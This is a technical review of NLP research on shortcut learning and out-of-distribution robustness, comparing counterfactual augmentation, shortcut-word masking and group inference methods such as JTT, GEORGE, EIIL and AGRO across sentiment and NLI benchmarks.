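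Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half rewritten. The table shows their accuracy on new sources, with the classifiers trained only on original reviews listed first.

| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| Linear support vector machine | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
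| Recurrent network, no pretraining | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| Recurrent network on pretrained ELMo features | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points. These are large gains for natural data, and the training objective was plain ERM. However, accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews fell from 90.2% to 88.5%.

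But equal numbers of reviews may not be the right comparison for someone building a classifier. IMDb already has thousands more labelled reviews, whereas each rewrite took about five minutes and cost $0.65. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 19,000 original reviews, it scored 93.2% on IMDb with or without the rewrites. They compared accuracy on the new sources only for the smaller training sets, so we don't know how much adding rewrites to all the available data would help there.

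Another experiment suggests that the workers changed nearly everything that conveyed sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues deleted the passages that workers had edited and trained classifiers on the rest of each original review. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing. Naive Bayes, the support vector machine and the simple recurrent network scored 58% to 60%, presumably by using weak cues such as genre words.

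### Why the same idea fails on NLI

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit about 1,700 sentence pairs from SNLI. Workers revised each pair's premise twice and its hypothesis twice, which gave 8,300 pairs in all. The edits weakened the clues to the label in the hypothesis. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on the edited set.

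Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a more extensively pretrained relative of BERT, on the edited set and on five random samples of ordinary SNLI pairs, each the same size as the edited set. On MultiNLI, a different dataset, models trained on the edited set were no more accurate than those trained on the ordinary samples. They were more accurate than models trained on the 1,700 unedited pairs alone, so the edits helped as extra data, but they helped no more than newly written examples did. One likely reason is that a minimal edit repeats most of the original sentence, which makes the edited set less varied. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample.

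Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a more specific explanation. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady with two children who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. Changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" produces a contradiction. If workers always change the verb, the number stays the same in both versions and stops predicting the label, just as "horror" did. The method therefore removes any core feature that the workers leave unchanged. For a linear model, Joshi and He prove that editing too small a part of the core features can leave a larger error than not editing at all.

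RoBERTa was trained on one type of edit at a time. After training on edits that only inserted words, its accuracy was 79.3% on test examples of the same type, compared with 74.9% after training on ordinary SNLI data. The model trained on insertions did worse on other types of edit. It scored 67.8% on edits that replaced individual words, compared with 75.2% for ordinary data, and 55.0% on edits that changed a negation, compared with 69.3%. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when more types were mixed into a training set of fixed size.

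The benefit also depended on the amount of training data and the model. Edited data beat ordinary data on MultiNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. BERT scored 60.2% when trained on the full edited set, against 59.7% when trained on ordinary data, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% against 73.8%.

Editing can strengthen a shortcut. Joshi and He found that negation words were more strongly associated with contradiction in the edited data than in the original pairs. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not labelled contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues also found that training on edited data lowered accuracy on the negation stress test, even compared with training on the 1,700 unedited pairs.

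This method may work better for sentiment than for NLI because a long review expresses the same opinion in many places, and a worker has to change most of them to reverse it, while in NLI changing one word is often enough. But the sentiment gains also come from a small training set and models no stronger than BERT, and in NLI the advantage disappeared with more data or with RoBERTa.

### Masking shortcut words

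Wang and colleagues look for shortcut words automatically, in three steps:

1. Run a trained BERT classifier on its own kind of data and score each word by how much attention (the weight that the network gives a word when it combines them) the word receives. The highest-scoring words include both core features and shortcuts.
2. Score the words on a second dataset too. "Good" matters in both film and restaurant reviews, but "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews, so it remains a suspect.
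3. Replace each suspect with synonyms. A real sentiment word that belongs to one domain, such as "delicious", should survive this. When "loaf" replaced "bread" in one kitchen review, the prediction changed from negative to positive, which marks "bread" as a shortcut.

Human annotators then checked the top 50 candidates for each dataset. They confirmed all of them for the kitchen reviews, 56% for Yelp and 32% for SST-2. Wang and colleagues masked the confirmed words in the training data and retrained the classifier.

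| Training → test data | No masking | Masking in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Amazon Kitchen | 87.43 | 87.72 | +0.29 |
| SST-2 → Amazon Electronics | 84.30 | 84.13 | −0.17 |
| Kitchen → SST-2 | 71.45 | 72.82 | +1.37 |
| Kitchen → Electronics | 98.22 | 98.60 | +0.38 |
| Electronics → SST-2 | 73.05 | 74.08 | +1.03 |
| Electronics → Kitchen | 98.79 | 98.79 | 0.00 |

The average gain is about half a percentage point. The two largest gains are on SST-2, where the reported accuracies are consistent with testing on its usual validation set of 872 sentences. If Wang and colleagues used that set, the gains amount to 12 and 9 more sentences classified correctly, which could easily be due to chance.

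The classifier trained on kitchen reviews was 27 points less accurate on film sentences than on electronics reviews, and masking recovered little more than one of those points. Longer lists of words might recover more. But the result is also what one would expect if brand names do little harm in film reviews and most of the loss comes from unfamiliar language. (AGRO, which searches for groups instead of words, also has results on SST-2, which the next section covers.)

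### Robustness methods on distant sources

Yuan and colleagues used BOSS to compare plain fine-tuning, which is ERM starting from a pretrained model, with five other methods. Only one of these, an ensemble with a weak model in the style of Clark and colleagues, targets shortcuts directly. The other four are general techniques. EDA adds copies of the training texts with random word changes, and FreeLB trains on small worst-case changes to the word vectors. Focal loss gives more weight to examples where the model assigns the correct label a low probability, and label smoothing trains the model to assign the correct label a probability slightly below one.

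| Method | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST | Mean change on the three new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 90.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 75.2 | – |
| EDA | 91.7 | 46.4 | 48.0 | 75.8 | −0.7 |
| FreeLB | 91.4 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 76.7 | 0.0 |
| Focal loss | 91.0 | 46.2 | 50.1 | 76.8 | +0.2 |
| Label smoothing | 90.2 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 76.2 | −0.9 |
| Ensemble with a weak model | 50.7 | 41.8 | 55.0 | 63.4 | −4.1 |

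None of the five methods raised average accuracy on the new sources by more than 0.2 points, and three lowered it. Yet Yuan and colleagues had chosen the test sets partly because a model with ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, which should have favoured the five methods.

Results on the other tasks, which include NLI, toxic comment detection and question answering, were only slightly better. FreeLB, the most successful method, beat plain fine-tuning on 9 of the 15 new test sets across the five tasks. Its changes ranged from −2.4 to +6.1 points, with a mean of +0.9.

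The ensemble's results are weak evidence about removing shortcuts. It lost 40 points on Amazon, far more than such methods lose on their training distribution in other studies, and on two of the NLI test sets it scored exactly 17.8%, well below guessing. Its training probably failed. BOSS is therefore good evidence that general robustness techniques add little on distant sources, but it hardly tests methods designed for shortcuts. (Yuan and colleagues also tested large language models, which a later section covers.)

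### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the most direct recent test, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026, *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*) trained RoBERTa on three of four sources (film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets) and tested it on the fourth. Their own method, AGM, estimates how much each word contributes to the loss, flags the top quarter of the words in each text, and penalises the model for relying on them. This rule doesn't distinguish a Twitter username from a sentiment word such as "terrible", so it may suppress core features as well.

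They compared AGM with IRM, group DRO (using the sources as groups), DANN and Fish. DANN trains the network so that a second classifier cannot identify which source a text came from, and Fish favours updates that help on several sources at once. They did not train an ERM model on the three sources together, so the experiment can't show whether any method beats ERM on the same data. The closest comparison is with their RoBERTa model trained by ERM on a single source, with a third as much data. The table gives F1 on the new source, averaged over eight runs.

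| New source | ERM, best single source | DANN | IRM | Group DRO | Fish | AGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 90.9 | 90.3 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90.3 |
| Amazon | 93.8 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| Hotel reviews | 90.5 | 89.3 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 88.1 |
| Twitter | 71.0 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 70.3 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

ERM trained on one source scored higher than all five methods on IMDb and Twitter. Picking the best source after seeing the results inflates its score, but not by much, because Amazon was the best source for all three other test sets. The table contains no evidence that the specialised methods do better on new sources.

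Harkare and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion because they judge methods by the gap between F1 on the training sources and F1 on the new one. A better classifier can do worse on this measure. When Amazon was the new source, every method did better there than on the training sources. Group DRO had a larger gap than AGM, 3.3 points against 2.1, partly because it scored higher on Amazon.

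Gains are larger when researchers insert a shortcut into the training data and reverse it in the test data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an experiment with the language model Llama 3 8B in which training reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and all others had lower ones. The test data reversed this pattern. When the training prompts included an instruction to rely on ambiance, the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost to the shortcut. This method resembles a product of experts, with the instruction in place of the weak model.

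Grunenwald and colleagues' experiment with actors' names can be used to estimate how unreliable a shortcut must become before avoiding it improves accuracy. They used the ActorCorr dataset, which *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) built by turning IMDb reviews that mention actors into templates and inserting chosen names. ERM was 87.0% accurate when the name agreed with the review's sentiment and 57.4% when it conflicted. IRM with the strong penalty (λ = 100) was 72.6% and 67.1% accurate, which is 14.4 points worse than ERM when the name agreed and 9.7 points better when it conflicted. By the formula in the first section, IRM therefore beats ERM only if names agree with the sentiment less than 40% of the time. In the two training environments, they agreed 85% and 100% of the time. On the original reviews, with no inserted names, IRM was 4.3 points less accurate than ERM.

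## What happens when a method has to guess the groups?

Group inference assigns training examples to groups automatically, so methods such as group DRO can work without human labels for the shortcut. It often raises worst-group accuracy, especially when researchers tune it on validation data with group labels. There is much less evidence about accuracy on other datasets. In the broadest comparison on text, two simple methods mostly scored below ERM on new datasets, while a more elaborate one gained about a point on NLI and half a point on sentiment.

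### Guessing from mistakes

The simplest rule treats a model's mistakes as the conflicting examples. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turn this rule into a method called JTT, which has two stages:

1. Train a model by ERM for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples that it gets wrong (the error set).
2. Train a new model on the same data, with each example in the error set repeated a fixed number of times.

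Training of the first model has to stop early because a fully trained network would fit nearly all its training data and leave the error set almost empty.

On Waterbirds, JTT's error set is a reasonable guess at ERM's worst group, waterbirds on land. This group makes up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the error set, which contains 87.5% of the group. On MultiNLI, the guess is poor. ERM's worst group there, neutral examples with a negation word, makes up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set. The error set contains 67.1% of that group, so it must hold about 30% of all the training data. Most of the MultiNLI examples that JTT repeats are therefore ones that an undertrained model misclassifies for other reasons. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, but only from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI, where average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%.

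Some of the Waterbirds gain comes from examples that match the spurious correlation. Besides conflicting examples, the error set contains many waterbirds on water, which belong to the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the set, worst-group accuracy fell by 6 points.

JTT needs no group labels for training, but these results depend on having them for tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. ERM, tuned for worst-group accuracy, scored 72.6% and 47.2%. A small labelled set was enough, however. With 119 validation images, JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, though with half as many it reached only 76.0%. (SubpopBench, where JTT was about level with ERM on average, gave it no group labels at all.)

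Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, replace the error set with a continuous weight. Their method, LfF, trains two networks at the same time, and the first is biased on purpose. Its loss is

(1 − p_y^q) / q,

where p_y is its probability for the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p_y^q. With q = 0.7, an example that the network already predicts with 90% probability keeps 93% of its gradient, while one at 10% keeps only 20%. The network therefore keeps learning from whatever it found easy at the start.

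The second network uses the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by

ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D),

where ℓ_B is the biased network's ordinary loss on the example and ℓ_D is the second network's. Suppose that the biased network gives the correct label 95% on an aligned example and 5% on a conflicting one, while the second network gives 70% and 40%. The weights are then 0.13 for the aligned example and 0.77 for the conflicting one.

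Both methods assume that networks learn the shortcut before the core feature. Nam and colleagues found that a shortcut does harm only when it is easier to learn than the core feature. They trained a network to name coloured digits in a dataset where colour and digit almost always went together, and it scored 50.3% on balanced test data, compared with 96.4% after training on balanced data. A network trained to name the colour scored almost 100% with either training set.

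To guess the groups well, a method needs the network to learn the shortcut early, as well as before the core feature. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) built two versions of an image dataset. Networks learn the shortcut quickly in one version and more slowly in the other, though still before the core feature. With the fast shortcut, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 63.5%, close to the 64.4% from balancing the true groups. With the slow one, JTT scored 55.8% and balancing the true groups scored 69.9%. JTT still beat ERM by a wide margin in both cases, but its guesses were much worse when the shortcut took longer to learn.

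### Guessing from features and from instability

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which guesses the groups from a model's features instead of its mistakes. It trains a model by ERM and, within each class, clusters the features that reach the last layer. It then runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. The reasoning is that if a model makes more errors on one hidden group than on the rest of its class, that group must lie further towards the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the features must separate it at least partly.

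GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, where the worst group is blond men. Group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3% on CelebA. The clusters explain much of this gap. One cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of that cluster. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a separate pretrained network, this share rose to 93% and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%. On their other datasets, the separate features did worse than the ERM model's.

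Unlike JTT, GEORGE did not use group labels even for tuning. It selects the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster. This estimates true worst-group accuracy better than overall accuracy does, but is still optimistic. On Waterbirds, for example, the ERM model scored 97.3% overall, 76.8% on its worst cluster and 63.3% on the true worst group.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces EIIL, which infers environments for IRM when the data have no environment labels. EIIL takes a fixed reference model, usually trained by ERM, and searches for the split of the training data into two environments that maximises the model's IRM penalty. It then trains a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

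Colored MNIST shows why this can work. With the original environments, the penalty for the colour model was 0.015, as calculated earlier. The most extreme split puts every example where the colour is right into one environment and the rest into the other. The same formula gives that split a penalty of about 2.24, roughly 150 times as large. In the experiments, IRM reached 68.4% accuracy on the reversed test data with EIIL's environments and 65.5% with the original ones, while ERM reached 13.8%.

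EIIL's way of guessing the groups depends on a reference model that relies on the shortcut. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise until ERM used the digit's shape, ERM did well and EIIL failed.

The search is also slow on large datasets, so Creager and colleagues derived a faster approximation. It groups examples by the reference model's confidence, then splits each group into two environments whose labels differ as much as possible. One way to do this is to put all examples with one label in one environment and the rest in the other. They report that on CivilComments, the approximation separated the reference model's errors from its correct predictions, much as JTT does.

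### AGRO's two rounds

JTT, GEORGE and EIIL each fix a rule for what a group looks like. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a second network, the grouper, against the classifier. For each training example, the grouper receives the correct label, the probabilities that an ERM model gives to every label, and a pretrained network's representations of the input before and after fine-tuning. The ERM probabilities come from cross-validation, so the model that predicts an example hasn't trained on it and still makes informative errors. The grouper outputs a probability for each of m groups, so an example can belong partly to several.

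Training alternates between two rounds:

1. In the primary round, the grouper is frozen and the classifier learns. AGRO computes the average loss of each group, counting each example in proportion to its probability of belonging there. The groups with the highest losses, up to a fraction α of the data, get a weight of 1/α, and the rest get 0.1. With α = 0.2, the worst groups have 50 times the weight of the others.
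2. In the adversary round, the classifier is frozen and the grouper learns. It changes the group probabilities to make the loss of the worst group as high as possible.

Suppose a frozen classifier has a loss of 0.1 on eight examples and 2.0 on two others. If the grouper spreads both kinds evenly over two groups, each group has an average loss of 0.48. If it puts the two hard examples in one group and the other eight in the second, the average losses are 2.0 and 0.1. The next primary round will then concentrate on the hard examples.

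If AGRO's grouper, the model that assigns examples to groups, starts from random values, it tends to put every example in the same group, which reduces AGRO to ERM. Paranjape and colleagues therefore first train the grouper to reproduce the clusters found by DOMINO, a method that groups examples with similar inputs, labels and predictions.

The rounds could repeat many times, but the reported experiments use only one adversary round because more rounds brought no further gains and took a lot of compute. The classifier first trains for three epochs with random groups, which amounts to a weak form of ERM. The grouper then trains for one to five epochs, and the classifier trains again with the new groups for as long as the ERM baseline does. In practice, AGRO therefore has the same outline as GEORGE, except that it learns the groups instead of using plain clustering.

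Paranjape and colleagues also select models without group labels. They choose the checkpoint that does best on the worst groups that AGRO has found, again up to the fraction α. For a fair comparison, they choose each rival's checkpoint using that method's own guess: the ERM model's errors for JTT, the worst cluster for GEORGE and the worst class for EIIL. For ERM, they use the whole validation set. The choice of α may be an exception, because the appendix also says that they tuned it on known worst groups. They can't have done this on SST-2, where no such groups were available.

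### Results on known shortcuts

The first experiment used stronger pretrained networks than BERT and measured their accuracy on groups that earlier researchers had identified. Group DRO received the true groups for the first shortcut in each dataset.

| Accuracy (%) | ERM | Group DRO | JTT | GEORGE | EIIL | AGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, all examples | 87.0 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 58.4 | 86.4 | 85.3 |
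| MultiNLI, negation group | 75.8 | 84.2 | 71.9 | 54.3 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| MultiNLI, word-overlap group | 45.5 | 43.1 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 51.8 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 90.2 | 97.7 | 83.5 | 96.2 | 78.8 | 96.2 |
| CelebA, blond men | 39.6 | 86.8 | 75.8 | 57.7 | 55.5 | 69.2 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments mentioning Black people | 58.3 | 71.7 | 40.7 | 52.8 | 88.7 | 72.0 |

AGRO beat ERM on nine of the ten known groups in the full results, by 13.4 points on average. (The paper's figure of 25.5% is relative to ERM's accuracy.) On MultiNLI, AGRO improved accuracy on both the negation and word-overlap groups. Group DRO, which had information only about negation, became slightly less accurate on the word-overlap group.

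GEORGE's low accuracy on MultiNLI came more from model selection than from training. When Paranjape and colleagues instead selected checkpoints by accuracy on the negation group, its accuracy rose from 54.3% to 76.0% on that group and from 58.4% to 85.4% overall. With the same rule, ERM reached 78.0% on the negation group, ahead of JTT, GEORGE and EIIL but behind AGRO, which stayed at 82.3%.

Ten annotators also checked whether the examples within each of AGRO's groups had anything in common. They saw a few examples from one group and picked which of two new examples belonged to it. They were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some groups matched plausible shortcuts, such as "only" or "all" in neutral hypotheses. Others are harder to call spurious. One MultiNLI group contained contradictions in which the two sentences use antonyms, and an antonym is often what makes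 a hypothesis false. A search for high losses can also find mislabelled examples as easily as ones that conflict with a shortcut. With 500 groups on CelebA, AGRO found one made up of pictures of a ginger-haired celebrity whom the dataset labels as blond.

### Results on other datasets

The second experiment bears more directly on whether these methods beat ERM out of distribution. Paranjape and colleagues trained models on MultiNLI and SST-2 and tested them on other datasets for the same tasks, averaging over three runs. The first three NLI tests below come from a suite designed to expose shortcuts. WaNLI contains examples that a language model generated and people revised, and ANLI contains examples that people wrote to fool existing models.

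| Trained on MultiNLI, tested on | ERM | GEORGE | EIIL | AGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues in one sentence | 80.3 | 78.3 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Logical inference | 88.5 | 81.8 | 87.9 | 89.2 |
| Stress tests | 76.8 | 71.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| HANS | 74.6 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| WaNLI | 60.8 | 55.9 | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| SNLI | 83.2 | 80.8 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 29.0 | 34.9 |
| **Mean** | **70.6** | **66.7** | **69.2** | **71.9** |

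The paper reports an average gain over ERM of 3.0% for AGRO, but this is again a relative figure, equal to 1.25 points of accuracy. More than half of the gain comes from ANLI, where accuracy rose from 30.2% to 34.9%. ANLI has three labels, so accuracy went from just below chance to just above it. Without ANLI, the mean gain is 0.7 points. The gains of 1.6 points on SNLI and 2.3 points on WaNLI are more relevant to ordinary use.

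AGRO scored 1.5 points below ERM on HANS, but this is weak evidence that it is worse. If these models vary as much between runs as BERT did for Honda and colleagues, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The same caution applies to EIIL, which lost 7.5 points on HANS but only 0.4 on average over the other six tests. GEORGE's losses are more widespread, averaging 3.3 points even without HANS.

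It isn't clear which GEORGE model these scores describe, though. A model that gets only 58.4% of MultiNLI right, as in the previous table, is very unlikely to get 80.8% of SNLI right. The two tables probably report different checkpoints.

The first sentiment row shows accuracy on SST-2 itself. Contrast and CAD are sets of IMDb reviews that people edited to change their sentiment.

| Trained on SST-2, tested on | ERM | GEORGE | EIIL | AGRO |
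|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (in-distribution) | 92.9 | 87.1 | 66.4 | 92.0 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 88.6 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 85.2 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 83.9 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.6 |
| Yelp | 91.6 | 91.9 | 84.1 | 92.0 |
| IMDb | 86.0 | 85.7 | 64.5 | 86.8 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 83.6 | 56.8 | 86.7 |
| CAD | 90.8 | 90.0 | 58.2 | 90.4 |
| **Mean of the six new datasets** | **87.7** | **87.3** | **64.9** | **88.3** |

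AGRO beats ERM by a mean of 0.6 points on the new datasets, but without SemEval it is 0.2 points below ERM. GEORGE does even better than AGRO on SemEval, beating ERM by 5.2 points, but both methods score 3 to 5 points below ERM on Sentiment140. Both datasets consist of tweets, so neither method consistently gains or loses even on one kind of source.

EIIL failed differently, scoring only 66.4% on SST-2 itself. A model that has lost 26 points on its training distribution will usually do badly elsewhere too, so we can learn almost nothing about distribution shift from these scores.

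Not all the results labelled "EIIL" test the original method. Paranjape and colleagues used the class labels as groups on the large datasets, saying that the original researchers had done the same. But Creager and colleagues report that their groups on CivilComments were the reference model's errors and correct predictions. For SST-2, the main text of the AGRO paper describes the original search, while the appendix says that only Waterbirds used it. The MultiNLI results therefore test group DRO with classes as groups, and the SST-2 results test either that or the original method.

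Two further tasks gave mixed results. Models trained to recognise paraphrased questions were tested on PAWS, whose pairs share the same words in a different order. EIIL scored 5.6 points above ERM and AGRO 3.7 above, while GEORGE scored 7.2 below. But every model compared scored under 45%, worse than random guessing, and EIIL scored 8.4 points below ERM on the original question pairs. On a new dataset of photographs, AGRO scored 1.4 points above ERM, while GEORGE scored 2.6 below and EIIL 25.5 below.

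Over all 15 new test sets, GEORGE scored below ERM on 12 and EIIL on 13. AGRO scored above it on 11.

### The overfitting hypothesis

To explain the losses, Paranjape and colleagues hypothesise that GEORGE and EIIL overfit to noisy groups in the in-domain data, so what the models learn from them doesn't carry over to new datasets. Simple grouping rules may produce such groups, and group DRO concentrates on whichever groups have high training loss.

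The experiment didn't test this directly. A direct test would compare each model's accuracy on its inferred groups in training with its accuracy on the same kinds of groups in new data, or change only the groups and measure OOD accuracy again. The OOD comparison changes the checkpoint rule along with the groups, and GEORGE's results on MultiNLI show how much that rule can matter.

The closest evidence is an experiment that compared different groupings by worst-group accuracy, not OOD accuracy.

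| Source of the groups | MultiNLI, negation group | Waterbirds, waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 74.0 | 90.2 |
| Clusters of features | 74.1 | 63.9 |
| DOMINO clusters (features, labels and predictions) | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| AGRO without pretrained features | 79.2 | 94.7 |
| AGRO | 80.6 | 96.2 |

On Waterbirds, groups from feature clusters left the model 26 points below ERM on the very group that group DRO is supposed to protect. A bad guess can clearly do harm, then, but the experiment doesn't establish that overfitting is the cause. (The next section covers other explanations and more direct tests.)

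### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Most recent papers on group inference report only worst-group accuracy and sometimes average accuracy on the same dataset. For example, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* compares its method this way with GEORGE, EIIL and JTT on five image datasets.

*Let Samples Speak* covers text as well as images, and reports an average gain of about 20 points in worst-group accuracy. Its method, NSF, flags examples whose features lie closer to another class's average than to their own. In the paper's theory, if the shortcut is right with probability ρ and its feature is B times as large as the core feature, this rule separates aligned from conflicting examples only if B²(2ρ − 1) is greater than 1. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time needs B to be just above 1.05, but one that is right 60% of the time needs B to be above 2.2. The method therefore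 suits strong shortcuts, and would probably miss the many weak ones in sentiment data.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, how much closer an example is to its own class than to the other, but splits the training data at the median to get two environments for IRM. In about 5% of Waterbirds images, the bird conflicts with the background. Even if all of these images fell into the lower half, they would make up only about 10% of it, but IRM doesn't need a clean separation. ProME's average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. ProME still relies heavily on those labels, because it uses a labelled validation set to refit the last layer and to choose the model. The earlier methods' scores also come from their own papers, not from a rerun under the same conditions.

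*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a rise in worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, but only from a single run on Waterbirds. Its detector flagged about twice as many examples as the minority groups contain, but this did little harm because it gave extra weight to only a few aligned images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gave group DRO, DFR and other methods labels from SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions that a model relies on. Worst-group accuracy was generally lower than with the true labels. Model selection was also unreliable because some validation sets had only two examples per minority group.

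Two recent methods do report accuracy on other text datasets. One is InterpoLL, which gained about three points on out-of-domain NLI data, as described earlier. The other is UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built to find shortcuts that people can read and check. It works in four steps:

1. A language model looks at unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
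2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. Language models edit examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern.
4. The code for the confirmed patterns sorts the training data into groups, and DFR retrains the last layer on a balanced selection.

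The third step matters because a pattern can predict a label even if the model doesn't use it. Of the ten patterns tested on MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The confirmed patterns included word overlap and negation, which UNMASK found without prior information about either.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested the MultiNLI models on SNLI, ANLI and HANS. Accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.6 points, a gain as large as the best from methods given a description of the shortcut, although word overlap was one of the patterns UNMASK had just removed. On sentiment, the third step found no pattern the classifier relied on, and retraining with the rejected patterns anyway did not help.

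## Why can the wrong groups leave a model worse than ERM?

Training on guessed groups gives some examples much more weight than others, and if the guess is bad, the wrong examples get the extra weight. The groups may contain many mislabelled examples, follow a feature unrelated to the shortcut, or reveal one shortcut while leaving another in place. Even a thorough search for groups can fail, because the data are often consistent with more than one answer about which feature is spurious. Researchers have tested these explanations mostly on data with planted shortcuts, and seldom on new natural datasets.

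### Wrong labels in the high-loss groups

An example with a wrong label has a high loss for the same reason as a conflicting example: the model's prediction disagrees with the label. Suppose that a dataset has two labels and 10,000 training examples. The shortcut conflicts with the true label in 5% of them, and annotators mislabelled a random 5%. A model that follows the shortcut then makes 950 errors. Half of these are conflicting examples with correct labels, and the other half are aligned examples with wrong labels. (In another 25 examples, the shortcut and the annotator are both wrong, so they agree.)

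The shortcut becomes useless only when the 950 errors together weigh as much as the other 9,050 examples, so each error needs about 9.5 times its usual weight. Wrong labels then make up 25% of the total weight, up from 5%. If the shortcut conflicted with only 1% of the examples, wrong labels would make up 42%. A large network can memorise these labels instead of learning the core feature.

An aligned example with a wrong label has the same combination of label and shortcut as a real conflicting example, so both end up in the same group even if humans label the shortcut. Guessing the groups from a model's errors makes the problem worse by adding ambiguous examples, which no label fits well.

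Training the first model with a loss that resists label noise does not help either. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) explains that such a model's predictions still differ from the wrong labels, so those examples still count as errors. The paper proposes cleaning the labels before looking for errors.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, studied how noise affects distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) without groups, which concentrates on the examples with the highest losses. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, two versions of DRO scored 68.2% and 67.3% on the worst of four demographic groups, while ERM scored 68.8%. The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss under ERM, retrained the model, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of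 the 5,049. After this, DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO's accuracy fell substantially, but ERM's changed little.

The flipped labels are better evidence than the removal of the hardest examples. Removing those examples gives DRO less to concentrate on, so it behaves more like ERM, and some of them may have had correct labels.

Zhai and colleagues' method, DORO, ignores a small fraction of the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 63.9% to 68.0%, compared with 64.6% for ERM. But the fraction is hard to choose, because real conflicting examples also have high losses. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell as DORO ignored more examples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) shows that this kind of filter can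 fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

### Groups that follow the wrong feature

A model can be less accurate for one group than another even when the feature that defines the groups isn't the cause. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Balancing the sexes in training did not close the gap. The model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

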